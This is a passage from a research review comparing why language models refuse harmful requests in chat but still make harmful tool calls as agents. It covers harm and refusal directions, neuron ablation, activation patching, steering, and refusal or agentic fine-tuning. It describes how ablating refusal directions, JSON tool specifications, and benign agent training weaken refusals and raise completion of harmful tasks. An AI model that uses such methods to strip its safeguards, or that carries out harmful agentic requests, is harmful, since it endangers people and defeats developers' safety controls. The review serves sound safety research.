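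In all seven dense models, with groups of at least 800 neurons, disabling the neurons specific to one setting (tools or chat) lowered that setting's harm reading more than disabling the other setting's neurons. With 8,000 neurons, the average difference was 0.31 to 1.58 standard deviations for tools and 0.73 to 2.48 for chat. Disabling a setting's own neurons also had more effect than disabling the random group, so general disruption doesn't explain the result. The separation is partial, though, and in Qwen3 8B only half of the harmful requests showed it in both settings.

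The test failed in gpt-oss 20B, where the other setting's neurons sometimes had the larger effect. This is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts. The researchers also repeated the test on attention heads, the units that make up the attention component. In 8 of 28 comparisons across the dense models, the heads selected for the other setting lowered the reading more than the setting's own heads did, and in 6 of 28 the random heads did. This doesn't show that the two settings share heads, because other heads may compensate for the loss of a few. However, the separation is clear only for MLP neurons.

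The test shows that some neurons reliably matter more in one setting than in the other. It can't show that the two computations are wholly separate, because the selection favours neurons that differ between the settings. The test measured the harm reading, not refusal, and Rodríguez and colleagues don't report whether disabling these neurons changed what the models did.

### One reading, two thresholds

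The main evidence that models register harm and act anyway comes from comparing chat and tool requests with the same harm reading. Rodríguez and colleagues plotted the refusal rate against this reading in both settings. In chat, the rate was high almost regardless of the reading, while with tools it stayed low up to a certain reading and then rose steeply. Among the third of requests with the lowest readings, the models refused 43 to 98 percentage points more often in chat. The gap was smaller among the third with the highest readings.

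The threshold is the reading at which a model refuses half the time. With tools, it fell within the range of readings for the harmful requests in all eight models. In chat, it fell below that range in five, so for those models the data show only that the threshold is low. This matches the invented example in which the reading stays at 4. The model refuses in chat, where the threshold is 1, and makes the tool call when it has tools, where the threshold is 6.

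The way chat refusals were scored could create part of this pattern. Refusals because the model lacks an ability don't depend on harm, so they would raise the chat curve most where readings are low, which is where the gap is largest. This problem is most serious for the two Llama models, which usually gave no reason for refusing, and much smaller for Qwen3 8B and the Gemma 4 models. The threshold therefore seems likely to be higher with tools, but how much higher is uncertain.

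The model may also not recognise harm equally well in chat and tool prompts that have the same score. The comparison uses one scale for both, but the directions that best separate harmful from harmless prompts differ between the two settings, in some models by a lot. If later layers use a different direction for harm when tools are present, a request with the same score could give those layers a weaker signal. Refusal is well described as a threshold on this measurement, but nobody has located a component that applies one.

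### Evidence that the harm signal also weakens

In another preprint, *Tool Specifications Matter*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) found greater damage to the signal itself. They had another model rewrite each of 400 harmful requests into a benign one with as few changes as possible. They computed a direction from harmful and benign requests. They call it a refusal direction, but this report calls a direction computed that way a harm direction.

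In Llama 3.1 8B, the chat direction scored 0.927 at sorting chat prompts but only 0.740 at sorting agent prompts. The score fell from 0.901 to 0.786 in Qwen3 8B and from 0.921 to 0.815 in Mistral 7B. A direction estimated from agent prompts raised Llama's score to 0.834, so about half of Llama's fall came from using a direction that didn't fit agent prompts, and the other half remained even with one that did.

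Pan and colleagues traced most of the loss to the tool specifications, which describe the functions a model can call. Developers usually write these in JSON, a format with brackets and named fields. The table shows how well the chat direction sorted requests as the researchers changed the prompt.

| Prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 0.927 | 0.901 | 0.921 |
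| With agent role and tool-use instructions | 0.891 | 0.863 | 0.885 |
| With tool specifications in JSON | 0.740 | 0.786 | 0.815 |
| With the same specifications as plain text | 0.885 | 0.845 | 0.898 |
| With JSON kept but its words made meaningless | 0.776 | 0.770 | 0.827 |

Writing the tool specifications as plain text restored the sorting of harmful from harmless requests to roughly its level before the tools were added. Removing the specifications' meaning but keeping their format hardly helped. A chat prompt padded to the same length still scored 0.867–0.916, so length doesn't explain the drop either.

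They also measured the average change in activations when a specification switched from plain text to JSON. In Llama 3.1 8B, this change pointed away from the harm direction at every layer for harmful requests. Subtracting it from the activations raised refusals of harmful requests from 5.0% to 47.5%, with 7.5% of outputs malformed. At twice the strength, 77.5% were malformed. They compared the angles with random directions but don't report steering with a random direction as a control, so some of the steering effect may not be specific to the format, although random damage wouldn't normally produce coherent refusals.

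The same researchers also used a more direct behavioural test of recognition. They asked each model whether a request was unsafe, and blocked the tools if it answered yes. Llama 3.1 8B refused 6.2% of AgentHarm's harmful requests when the tool specifications were in JSON and 72.2% when they were in plain text. Qwen3 8B's refusal rate rose from 36.9% to 73.3% with plain text, but GPT-5.4-mini's fell from 66.4% to 57.4%. The results for Llama and Qwen suggest that the JSON format impaired their judgement of harm, not only the step from judgement to refusal, although they might also have called a tool instead of answering the question.

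The two preprints disagree less than their conclusions suggest. In the dense models that Rodríguez and colleagues tested, the harm reading was lower with tools for 81–100% of requests. They argue that this drop is part of a broad change in activations and isn't specific to harm. The shift along the harm direction fell between the 26th and 60th percentiles of shifts along 400 random directions, after adjusting for how much activations normally vary. But a general shift can still weaken refusals if later layers depend on the harm reading. Most likely, the models keep most of the information about harm, but the reading drops somewhat and a given reading leads to refusal less often than it would without tools.

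Recognition may fade further as a task goes on. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) reports that models that process both images and text refuse harmful requests less often when they use tools. The paper attributes this partly to the original request becoming less prominent as tool outputs accumulate, and partly to the model focusing on the tool results. Repeating the request and image before the final response restored some of the refusals. The harm readings above were taken at the decision position before the first tool call, so they can't show whether the signal persists through several rounds of output.

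### What a harm reading can establish

A direction can separate harmful from benign requests without representing harm. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers on the activations of several open-weight models and found that the classifiers had learned typical phrasings and alarming words. The classifiers were more than 98% accurate on requests from their training datasets, but they correctly identified fewer than half of the harmful requests from other datasets, and in some cases almost none. When the researchers replaced the harmful content but kept the phrasing, for example by changing a question about making a bomb into one about making bread, the classifiers still labelled most of the new requests malicious.

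The same problem could affect the transfer from chat to tools. Rodríguez and colleagues kept each request unchanged in both settings, so a direction that responded only to words such as "drugs" would also transfer. AgentHarm also contains several versions of some requests, including two that ask for a blog post accusing the same fictional company of spying. If versions of the same request were used both to estimate the direction and to test it, the AUROCs would be somewhat too high. The closely matched pairs that Pan and colleagues used make such cues less useful, which may partly explain their lower scores with tools.

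A second difficulty is the choice of position. Rodríguez and colleagues could not estimate a refusal direction for six of their eight models, which accepted too few harmful requests in chat. They used the harm direction as a stand-in because, where they could compare the two directions, the cosine between them was 76–97% of the highest value that estimation error allowed. However, Zhao and colleagues found that harm was clearest at the end of the instruction, while the decision position mainly reflected refusal. The cosine between their harm and refusal directions was only about 0.1 in Llama 2. A harm direction estimated at the decision position in chat may therefore largely measure whether the model is about to refuse.

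Llama 3.1 8B refused only about a tenth of harmful requests when it had tools, but the tool direction still separated harmful requests from benign ones with a score of 0.892. An intention to refuse therefore can't fully explain the separation. Reading the activations at the end of the instruction, with tools present, would test more directly whether the model recognises harm.

Even a genuine harm signal may not affect the model's decision. Researchers can often decode information from activations that the model doesn't use, and neither a high AUROC nor the neuron test shows that the harm signal affects the tool call. To test this, researchers would have to change the harm direction and see whether the tool calls change. Rodríguez and colleagues ablated refusal directions at graded strengths, but not the harm direction.

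The experiments were run with reasoning modes off where possible, so the results may not apply to agents that write out their thoughts before acting. A model that recognises harm but doesn't connect it to refusal might make the connection while reasoning. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model in the study by Tang and colleagues, acted safely in only 15.6% of runs, no better than some ordinary models. However, it is only one model, and a fairly old one.

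These experiments also don't show where the difference between chat and tools comes from. It could arise in pretraining, safety training, tool-use training or some combination of these. Pan and colleagues suggest that tool-use training repeatedly pairs JSON specifications with tool calls, so the format itself becomes a cue to act. That would fit their finding that the format matters more than the meaning, but they didn't compare models before and after tool-use training.

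## Whether the chat refusal direction controls the tool call

Three preprints, by Gupta et al., Nawal et al. and Rodríguez et al., test whether changing a model's activations along a direction linked to refusal changes its tool calls. If chat and tool use share one refusal mechanism, strengthening the chat refusal signal should prevent unsafe calls, and removing it should increase them. The preprints' results look contradictory at first.

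### The signal before an unsafe call

Gupta and colleagues measured each prompt's component, with and without tools, along the harmful-versus-benign direction derived from chat prompts (the chat direction). In 96 matched pairs of harmful requests, the component was clearly lower with tools in four of the five models and hardly changed in the fifth, Llama 3.1 70B.

A lower component along the refusal direction predicted an unsafe call in all five models, with AUROCs from 0.76 in Mistral 7B to 0.86 in Llama 3.1 70B. It's odd that the component predicted unsafe calls best in Llama, the only model where tools hadn't weakened it. The component helps predict which requests Llama will act on, but a drop in it can't explain why Llama refuses less with tools.

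Predicting the calls is also weak evidence that the signal controls them. The prompts used four styles of phrasing and three system prompts, one of which contained safety instructions. These differences could affect both the signal and the calls without one causing the other. In a related test, Nawal and colleagues trained classifiers to tell calls on harmful requests from calls on neutral rewrites. A classifier given only the text (AUROC 0.97–0.98) did about as well as one given the model's activations (0.97–0.99).

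### Restoring the signal

Activation patching overwrites an internal value in one run with the value from a matched run. Gupta and colleagues used it to restore the chat signal in the tool setting. At one layer, they replaced the component along the chat direction with its value from the matched chat prompt:

x' = x_tool + (r̂·x_chat − r̂·x_tool) r̂

If the component is 7 in chat and 2 with tools, the patch adds 5 times r̂ and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged. Each model received 300 harmful prompts with tools. The table shows how often each model made an unsafe call before patching, and what percentage of those calls the patch prevented.

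| Model | Unsafe before patching | Unsafe calls that disappeared | Replaced by no call | Replaced by a safe call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 50 | 24 | 15 | 9 |
| Mistral 7B | 32 | 20 | 13 | 6 |
| Command R 7B | 12 | 34 | 29 | 6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 13 | 90 | 87 | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 61 | 13 | 9 | 3 |

Patching prevented only 13–34% of unsafe calls in four models, usually by stopping the call altogether. The Command R and Gemma figures are based on fewer than 40 unsafe calls each, and the 95% interval for Command R is 20–49%.

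Gupta and colleagues also report that 80–96% of the calls that the patched models still made were unsafe. They take this as a sign that the direction affects whether a model acts more than how safely it acts. But the figures match a calculation that covers only the prompts that led to unsafe calls before patching. In Qwen, 76% of those calls stayed unsafe and 9% became safe:

76 / (76 + 9) ≈ 0.89

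This is the reported figure for Qwen. Every call in this group was unsafe to begin with, so a high share afterwards isn't surprising.

The patch was also a fairly weak intervention. It changed one component at one layer, more than four-fifths of the way through the network. The earlier layers had already processed the request with the weaker signal, and few layers remained to use the stronger one. In Llama, the chat and tool values were almost equal on average, so the patch had little to restore. A low rate of prevention in that model is almost no evidence of what the direction controls.

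The high rate in Gemma is also hard to interpret, because Gupta and colleagues report no patching along a random direction, and some of the lost calls may reflect general disruption. At most 8% of the patched outputs in any model were gibberish, but a disrupted model could still write fluent text instead of making a call.

### Removing the direction

In a separate test, Gupta and colleagues ablated the chat direction at every layer and gave each model tools and 200 harmful prompts. The counts below are calculated from their reported rates. Each prompt is counted once, even if the model made several calls.

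| Model | Prompts with a call | Prompts with an unsafe call | Unsafe share of calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command R 7B | 27 → 46 | 24 → 36 | 89% → 78% |
| Mistral 7B | 85 → 94 | 65 → 70 | 77% → 74% |
| Qwen3 14B | 118 → 74 | 92 → 47 | 78% → 64% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 148 → 113 | 90 → 72 | 61% → 64% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 35 → 0 | 26 → 0 | none made |

Command R is the only model in which unsafe calls clearly increased, by 6 percentage points (95% interval 2 to 10). The number of unsafe calls is the number of calls multiplied by the unsafe share:

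before: 27 × 0.889 ≈ 24

after: 46 × 0.783 ≈ 36

If the unsafe share had stayed at 89%, the 46 calls would have included about 41 unsafe ones. The increase in calling therefore added about 17 unsafe calls, and the lower share removed about 5. The drop in the share may be due to chance, because with so few calls, a rough 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of 27 points to a rise of 6.

In Command R, then, the direction has more effect on whether the model acts than on how safely it acts. A refusal mechanism should work this way, though Gupta and colleagues treat the result as a limit on what the direction controls. If ablation makes the agent issue calls it would otherwise have withheld, most of those calls will be unsafe. Comparing harmful and benign requests would be more informative, because a direction that affected both equally would control tool use in general, but the ablation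 test used only harmful prompts.

Ablation did not clearly increase unsafe calls in the other models. Mistral's increase was within the margin of error, and unsafe calls fell by 22.5 points in Qwen and 9 points in Llama. Gemma's output broke down, so its rate of zero reflects lost ability. *PRISM* (2026), another study of activation interventions on single tool calls, measures harm, call validity and performance on benign tasks separately to avoid mistaking lost ability for safety.

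### Strengthening the direction

Gupta and colleagues compared harmful and benign requests when they steered the models by adding multiples of the chat refusal direction in the tool setting. The table shows the percentage of prompts on which the models made a tool call, without steering and at the weakest steering strength they tested.

| Model | Any call, harmful | Unsafe call, harmful | Any call, benign |
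|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 61 → 48 | 54 → 39 | 66 → 63 |
| Mistral 7B | 39 → 31 | 27 → 17 | 51 → 52 |
| Command R 7B | 12 → 4 | 12 → 4 | 42 → 40 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 77 → 49 | 52 → 36 | 93 → 71 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 15 → 4 | 12 → 4 | 39 → 7 |

In Qwen, Mistral and Command R, weak steering reduced tool calls on harmful requests by 21–67% and changed calls on benign ones by 5% or less, which is fairly good evidence that the direction represents something specific to harm in those models. Command R's calls on benign requests changed little, but it declined 18% of those requests in words, up from 3%. Among the calls Mistral still made, the unsafe share fell from 70% to 56%, so the direction may sometimes affect how a model acts as well as whether it makes a call. The effect was less selective in Llama, and in Gemma steering reduced calls on benign requests proportionally more than calls on harmful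 ones.

Stronger steering was much less selective. The strength that removed nearly all unsafe calls in Mistral and Llama also removed 87–90% of benign calls. At that strength, half the outputs in Qwen were gibberish. Gupta and colleagues conclude that steering is too blunt to serve as a safety control, which seems right for strengths high enough to prevent many unsafe calls.

Two studies of ordinary tool use suggest why strong steering has this effect. *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering* (2026) describes a general tool-use direction. Steering along it changed how often models called tools but mostly preserved which tool they chose for a task, and it also worked on tools that weren't used to estimate the direction. According to *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026), models call a tool by default when a prompt presents tools and a task, and certain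 internal features suppress the call when the user only wants an analysis. Harm could also suppress this default. Strong steering along the chat direction might then also reduce tool use in general. Gupta and colleagues didn't measure the overlap between their direction and a general tool-use direction.

### Whether the directions were good enough

Several of these results could come from a poorly chosen direction. *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reports that the selection procedure of Arditi and colleagues requires a KL divergence below 0.1 on harmless prompts and a layer in the first 80% of the network. The layer limit excludes directions close to the output, which may simply correspond to particular words. Removing such a direction could stop a model from writing "I cannot" without affecting its decision to refuse.

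The five layers Gupta and colleagues chose all lie 81–84% of the way through the models, just outside that limit. Choosing the layer where the two averages are furthest apart probably favours late layers, because activations tend to grow as layers add to them. A direction from a late layer might mostly encode whether the model will begin with prose or with a tool call. That could also explain why the interventions changed whether the models made a call more than they changed how safe the calls were.

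The table shows the KL divergence for each direction and how many layers in the searched range passed the check. The remaining columns give the percentage of harmful chat requests the model refused after different ablations.

| Model | KL divergence | Layers that passed | No ablation | Chat direction | Random direction | Average activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 1.59 | 4 of 21 | 78 | 94 | 78 | gibberish |
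| Mistral 7B | 0.25 | 0 of 17 | 49 | 33 | 47 | 50 |
| Command R 7B | 0.04 | 8 of 17 | 68 | 33 | 69 | 47 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11.34 | 0 of 32 | 66 | gibberish | 68 | gibberish |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.28 | 11 of 41 | 69 | 62 | 69 | 34 |

Ablating a random direction changed refusal by at most 2 points, so the chat direction's effects on chat refusals aren't due to disruption that any ablation would cause. The last column is a harder test because activations on different prompts share a large component, and an estimated direction may accidentally include some of it. In Llama, removing the average activation halved refusals, while removing the chat direction lowered them by only 7 points. In Command R, taking the shared component out of the chat direction before ablating it left refusals at 48% instead of 33%, so 15 points of the 35-point drop depended on the shared component.

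Even in chat, adding Qwen's direction and removing it both increased refusals. A model may default to refusing when an intervention disturbs it, which could also explain why Qwen's tool calls fell after ablation. The drop is therefore weak evidence that a refusal direction does not control Qwen's tool calls. Gemma's refusals also rose, to 100%, when Gupta and colleagues removed the common part of its direction to avoid gibberish.

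Lermen and colleagues independently ablated Llama 3.1 70B with a direction found by the original procedure. The model lost all 7 of its refusals as an agent and completed more harmful tasks. With the direction that Gupta and colleagues used, the same model made fewer tool calls. The tasks and prompts differed, but the choice of direction probably explains much of the difference in results. Qwen and Llama both had layers that passed the KL check, so repeating Gupta and colleagues' experiment with directions from those layers would be a straightforward test.

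Command R remains the best case, although its divergence on the benchmark's own benign prompts was 0.14, slightly above the limit. Ablation halved its refusals in chat, but with tools the number of harmful prompts that produced no tool call fell only from 173 to 154. So most of the missing calls didn't depend on this direction. Some weren't refusals, because Command R seldom uses tools even for benign requests. The cosine between its chat direction and the equivalent direction from tool prompts was only 0.39, so one estimated from tool prompts might have had more effect.

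### Llama's changing baseline

Gupta and colleagues report that the unmodified Llama 3.1 70B made unsafe calls on 29% of harmful requests in their main results, but on 45%, 52% and 61% in the baselines for their ablation, steering and patching experiments. They don't explain the difference.

Prompt selection is unlikely to explain why the patching baseline has a higher unsafe rate than the main results. In the main results, 29% of 384 ordinary tool prompts, or about 111, led to unsafe calls. The patching baseline had about 183 unsafe runs in 300, or 61%. Even if those 300 prompts had included all 111, the rate would have been only 37%. Including prompts with jailbreak-style pressure wouldn't explain the difference either, because Llama's rate on those was also 29%.

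Llama seems to have called tools about twice as often in the later experiments. In the main results, it made unsafe calls on 28.9% of harmful requests. At least 73% of each model's calls were unsafe, so Llama can have made calls on at most 0.289 / 0.73 ≈ 40% of those requests. In the baselines of the ablation and steering experiments, it made calls on 74% and 77%. A likely cause, though this is a guess, is a change in the software that ran the model or extracted its calls. The before-and-after comparisons within each experiment can still be valid, but Llama's rates aren't comparable across experiments.

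### Which part of a request affects the call

In the web-retrieval experiment by Nawal and colleagues, the requested operation affected tool calls more than the topic or the detail did. In a request to explain step by step how to produce a controlled substance, the drug is the topic, explaining how to produce it is the operation, and "step by step" is the detail. The researchers tested each request with every combination of original and neutral versions of these three parts.

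| Topic | Operation | Detail | Call rate, average of seven models (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Neutral | Removed | 86.3 |
| Original | Neutral | Removed | 84.8 |
| Neutral | Neutral | Original | 83.3 |
| Original | Neutral | Original | 81.6 |
| Neutral | Original | Removed | 74.0 |
| Neutral | Original | Original | 70.6 |
| Original | Original | Removed | 66.3 |
| Original | Original | Original | 48.8 |

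This is a factorial design, which allows a comparison for each part across all combinations of the other two. For the operation:

neutral: (86.3 + 84.8 + 83.3 + 81.6) / 4 = 84.0

original: (74.0 + 70.6 + 66.3 + 48.8) / 4 ≈ 64.9

The difference is the 19-point effect of the operation.

The effect of each part depends on the others, which the averages don't show. Restoring the harmful topic lowered the call rate by 22 points when the request had its original operation and detail, but by less than 2 points when the operation was neutral. Models seem to respond to the combination, which makes sense because explaining how to produce something is harmful only for some topics. However, the complete request was copied unchanged from HarmBench, while GPT-4o wrote the other seven versions. Part of the 22-point drop could therefore come from more natural wording or from models having seen these well-known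 requests in training.

A second control supports the conclusion that the topic alone has little effect. Nawal and colleagues kept the web address and the harmful topic but asked for something protective or educational, such as fact-checking. Six models each called the tool at least 99.7% of the time. Mistral 7B called it 33.4% of the time, consistent with its generally low rate of tool use.

### Removing the operation direction

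They then looked for the operation's effect in the activations at the decision position. They computed an operation direction by comparing requests with the original operation to requests with a neutral one, and a call direction by comparing harmful requests that led to a call to those that didn't. The cosine between the two directions was negative in every model, from −0.44 to −0.95, while cosines for random directions stayed within 0.06 of zero. A harmful operation therefore shifts the activations away from the pattern that precedes a call.

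To test whether this shift influences the decision, Nawal and colleagues removed the operation direction while the model responded. They estimated the direction and chose its layer on one set of requests, tested its removal on others, and compared the result with removing a random direction. On requests with the original operation, call rates rose by 9.5 points in Mistral-Nemo 12B, 8.0 in Granite 3.1 8B, 7.0 in Hermes 3 8B and 2.0 in Llama 3.1 8B. The intervals for the other three models included zero.

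The effect of removing the direction depended heavily on whether it was tested on new requests. Removing a direction estimated from the same requests used for testing raised tool calls by 50.7 points in Granite and 35.9 in Llama 3.1 8B. The effect also depended on the layer. In Qwen 2.5 7B, removing a direction from layer 9 lowered tool calls by 3.1 points, while removing one from the final layer raised them by 29.3.

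Mistral-Nemo's gain of 9.5 points over the random control is larger than its baseline in the factorial test would allow. In that test, the model had already called the tool in 572 of 588 runs (97%) with the original operation, so its rate could rise by less than 3 points. The larger gain is possible only if the control lowered the rate or the baseline was lower in the intervention runs. The second seems more likely, since removing a random direction had almost no effect when the researchers tested it on the full set of requests. They report only changes for the intervention runs, not baseline rates.

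The operation direction also doesn't seem specific to harm. Most models already called the tool on nearly all neutral requests, so removing the direction could raise those rates only slightly. In Mistral 7B, which had a lower starting rate, removal raised calls on neutral requests by 4.8 points but didn't affect calls on harmful ones. In three other models, tests on the full set of requests showed that removal led the models to call the tool on some neutral requests where they previously hadn't.

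### Steering along the direction for written refusal

Nawal and colleagues ran the most direct test of a link between written refusal and the tool call. With no tool present, they estimated a direction by comparing responses that refused on safety grounds with responses that complied. They then steered along that direction at the decision position with the tool present, and subtracted the effect of an equally strong push along a random direction.

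The comparison worked in four models, and the call rate changed in all of them. It fell by 71.4 points in Mistral-Nemo, 33.3 in Hermes 3 and 5.8 in Llama 3.1 8B, and rose by 11.9 in Qwen 2.5 7B. The other three models showed essentially no effect, but the test couldn't have detected one. In Granite and Llama 3.2 3B, the random push alone had already driven the call rate to its limit, and Mistral 7B made too few calls to begin with.

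The sign of the effect is uncertain because Nawal and colleagues don't clearly state whether the reported steering added or subtracted refusal. They describe Qwen's result as having the opposite sign, which suggests they added refusal and expected fewer calls. But the only steering strength they report is negative. If they subtracted refusal and calls fell, the result would contradict a shared mechanism in three models. They also chose the strength separately for each model, so the effect sizes aren't directly comparable. The experiment shows that the direction for written refusal can strongly influence tool calls, and that its effect varies between models.

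### Ablation at graded strengths

Rodríguez and colleagues asked how much ablation a refusal can withstand. They multiplied the part they removed by a strength λ:

x' = x − λ (r̂·x) r̂

A strength of 0.5 removes half of the component, 1 removes all of it, and 1.5 reverses it at half its original size. They computed two directions by comparing refused with accepted harmful requests. One used only tool prompts, and the other used both chat and tool prompts, with each setting's average activation subtracted first. They tested each direction in both settings, using only requests that the model had refused in both, and ignored strengths at which the model could no longer carry out benign tasks.

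Refusals broke down at a lower strength with tools than in chat in every model where they broke down in both settings. Many chat refusals survived every usable strength. Rodríguez and colleagues left out Llama 3.1 8B because it refused too rarely with tools. They also ran an automated search for added text that breaks refusals, which uses no estimated direction, and again found that refusals were weaker with tools.

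A higher threshold for refusal in the tool setting, for which they found separate evidence, could produce this pattern by itself. Ablation lowers a reading h along the direction to (1 − λ)h, so a refusal with threshold θ fails when

λ ≥ 1 − θ/h

Suppose the reading along the refusal direction is 8, and the model needs a reading of at least 1 to refuse in chat but at least 6 to refuse a tool call. Refusal would then fail at an ablation strength of 0.875 in chat and 0.25 in tool use. Chat and tool use could therefore share the direction completely and still lose refusal at different strengths. But chat refusals that survive the removal of the whole component must depend on something else as well.

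The way the directions were computed may also have favoured the result. Most of the models accepted few harmful requests in chat, so nearly all the examples of acceptance used for the combined direction came from tool prompts. That direction may therefore describe refusal with tools better than refusal in chat, despite the adjustment for each setting's average. Rodríguez and colleagues call the result suggestive for a similar reason, and they report no control with random directions for it.

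### Why the three studies differ

The researchers intervened on different directions and counted different outcomes, which accounts for much of the apparent disagreement.

| Study | Direction | Intervention | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | Harmful or benign request, from chat, late layers | Patching, ablation, steering | Unsafe calls to tools in four professional fields |
| Nawal and colleagues | Refusal or compliance in text, without tools | Steering | Any call to a read-only web tool |
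| Nawal and colleagues | Original or neutral operation, with the tool | Removal | Any call to a read-only web tool |
| Rodríguez and colleagues | Refused or accepted request, from tool prompts or both settings | Graded ablation | Strength at which refusal fails |

Gupta and Nawal both tested Mistral 7B, which makes the differences between their results easier to trace. With professional tools, the model made calls on 39% of harmful prompts, and weak steering reduced its unsafe calls by more than a third. With the web tool, it made calls on only 8%, so steering had almost nothing to reduce. The "no effect" result with the web tool comes from the tool and the task, and doesn't contradict the reduction found with professional tools.

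In Llama 3.1 70B, the estimated direction depends heavily on whether the model is in a chat or has tools. Gupta and colleagues found a cosine of 0.21 between the chat and tool directions, close to the 0.26 that Rodríguez and colleagues found with different requests. An intervention along the chat direction would therefore miss most of the difference between harmful and benign requests when this model has tools. The two directions were much more similar in Qwen, Mistral and Gemma, with cosines of 0.74–0.80.

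The outcomes also differ in how closely they correspond to refusal. A model can reasonably fetch a web page and then refuse, so a refusal direction needn't prevent that call. Some unsafe calls in Gupta and colleagues' experiment came from carelessness, and a refusal direction needn't prevent those either.

Gupta and colleagues' results support a weak version of the idea that chat and tool use share one mechanism. The chat signal was lower with tools in four models, and weak steering selectively reduced harmful calls in three. Under the strong version, restoring the signal should bring back safe behaviour, but in four of the five models it mostly didn't. Poor directions and a late, narrow patch could explain some of that failure, so the results don't rule out the strong version.

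Nawal and colleagues' results fit better with the second account, in which models recognise harm in both settings but turn that recognition into refusal differently. Written refusal and the tool call clearly affect each other in some models, but a single mechanism controlling both shouldn't produce effects that range from very large to slightly reversed. Rodríguez and colleagues argue directly for the second account. Their graded ablation fits it but adds little support, since a shared direction with two thresholds would produce the same order of failure.

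None of these interventions tests the third account, in which harm depends on judgments throughout a task. Gupta and Nawal examined the model's first decision, and the requests in all three studies were harmful from the start. The many unsafe calls that patching failed to prevent do not establish this account, because they could equally depend on other directions, layers or token positions at that first decision.

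## What refusal training and agent training do to harmful tool use

Training experiments can also test whether written refusal and tool calls share a mechanism. Steering and ablation depend on an estimated direction, and a poor estimate can hide a real connection. Fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further on a small set of examples, needs no such estimate. If the two behaviours share a mechanism, teaching a model to refuse in words should also make it withhold harmful tool calls, even if the training examples contain no tools.

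### Training on written refusals alone

Nawal and colleagues tried this in a pilot with their seven open-weight models. They trained each model on 80 harmful requests paired with short written refusals and 80 ordinary requests paired with helpful answers. None of the examples involved a tool. They then gave the models the web-retrieval tool and 296 harmful requests that weren't in the training set. The table shows the percentage of requests for which each model called the tool, before and after training. The benign requests ask for a summary of the same web pages.

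| Model | Harmful, before | Harmful, after | Benign, before | Benign, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.3 | 50.7 | 100.0 | 99.0 |
| Hermes 3 8B | 84.5 | 29.7 | 99.7 | 94.9 |
| Mistral-Nemo 12B | 89.9 | 28.4 | 100.0 | 95.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 64.2 | 28.0 | 100.0 | 80.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 69.6 | 99.0 | 99.3 | 100.0 |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 44.3 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 7.8 | 0.0 | 95.3 | 0.0 |

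Harmful calls fell by 19.6, 54.8 and 61.5 percentage points in the first three models, which still called the tool on nearly all benign requests. Granite and Mistral 7B stopped using the tool, and Qwen's output broke down into repeated tool-call markers. In Llama 3.2 3B, benign calls fell by 19 points and harmful calls by 36, so part of its change was probably specific to harmful requests too.

The three successful runs are evidence that written refusal and tool calls are partly linked, since training on text alone shouldn't otherwise have reduced harmful calls so selectively. The drop was also largest in Mistral-Nemo, then Hermes, then Llama 3.1 8B. In the steering experiment, the direction for written refusal affected calls in the same order. With three models, the two orders would match by chance one time in six.

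The trained models still made tool calls on 28–51% of harmful requests, which is harder to interpret. The link may be weak, or the models may not have fully learned to refuse in words. Nawal and colleagues don't report how often the models refused the same requests in chat, so the pilot can't distinguish between these explanations.

The link could also be shallow. The training taught the models to open their replies to harmful requests with a refusal phrase, and a model that has started writing prose may be less likely to go on to make a tool call. Knowing how many of the remaining calls came with a written refusal would help, but Nawal and colleagues report that share only for the untrained models.

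The researchers used one set of training settings and one random seed per model. A second seed might produce quite different drops, or turn a successful run into a failed one. The four problematic runs don't show that the link is missing in those models, because gentler training might have preserved their tool use. The pilot also has no control trained only on the 80 benign examples. Since no example contained a tool call, the training could have taught the models to answer in prose in general, as seems to have happened in Granite and Mistral 7B. The benign test checks for this only in page summaries. Testing the trained models on Nawal and colleagues' protective and educational requests would have shown whether they avoid harmful topics altogether, but the researchers report no such results.

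### Training agents on harmless tasks

Developers often fine-tune chat models to work better as agents, using recordings of successful agent work such as filling in web forms or writing code. These recordings usually contain nothing harmful and no refusals. Hahm, Min and colleagues (*Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, 2025) tested how this training affects safety. They trained three open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on web navigation and, separately, on code generation. They also trained two closed models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on the code data.

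For web agents, they measured ability on 165 tasks from WebArena-Lite and safety on 63 harmful tasks from WebDojo, a benchmark they built from imitation websites. WebDojo tasks include buying illegal goods and posting abuse, and take at most four steps. For code agents, they measured ability on household tasks in a text simulation and safety on 2,085 requests to run risky code. The table gives percentages before and after fine-tuning.

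| Training | Model | Benign tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web | Llama 3.1 8B | 2.4 → 22.4 | 23.8 → 61.9 | 31.8 → 7.9 |
| Web | GLM-4 9B | 5.5 → 17.0 | 27.0 → 54.0 | 3.2 → 4.8 |
| Web | Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.0 → 7.3 | 14.3 → 57.1 | 3.2 → 12.7 |
| Code | Llama 3.1 8B | 71.8 → 71.8 | 43.4 → 66.1 | 15.2 → 2.6 |
| Code | GLM-4 9B | 22.6 → 72.6 | 63.3 → 72.4 | 13.7 → 1.5 |
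| Code | Qwen 2.5 7B | 70.2 → 85.5 | 58.3 → 86.0 | 6.0 → 3.1 |
| Code | GPT-4o-mini | 41.1 → 70.2 | 30.1 → 42.0 | 40.1 → 37.0 |
| Code | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 50.8 → 83.9 | 50.2 → 77.8 | 19.9 → 3.2 |

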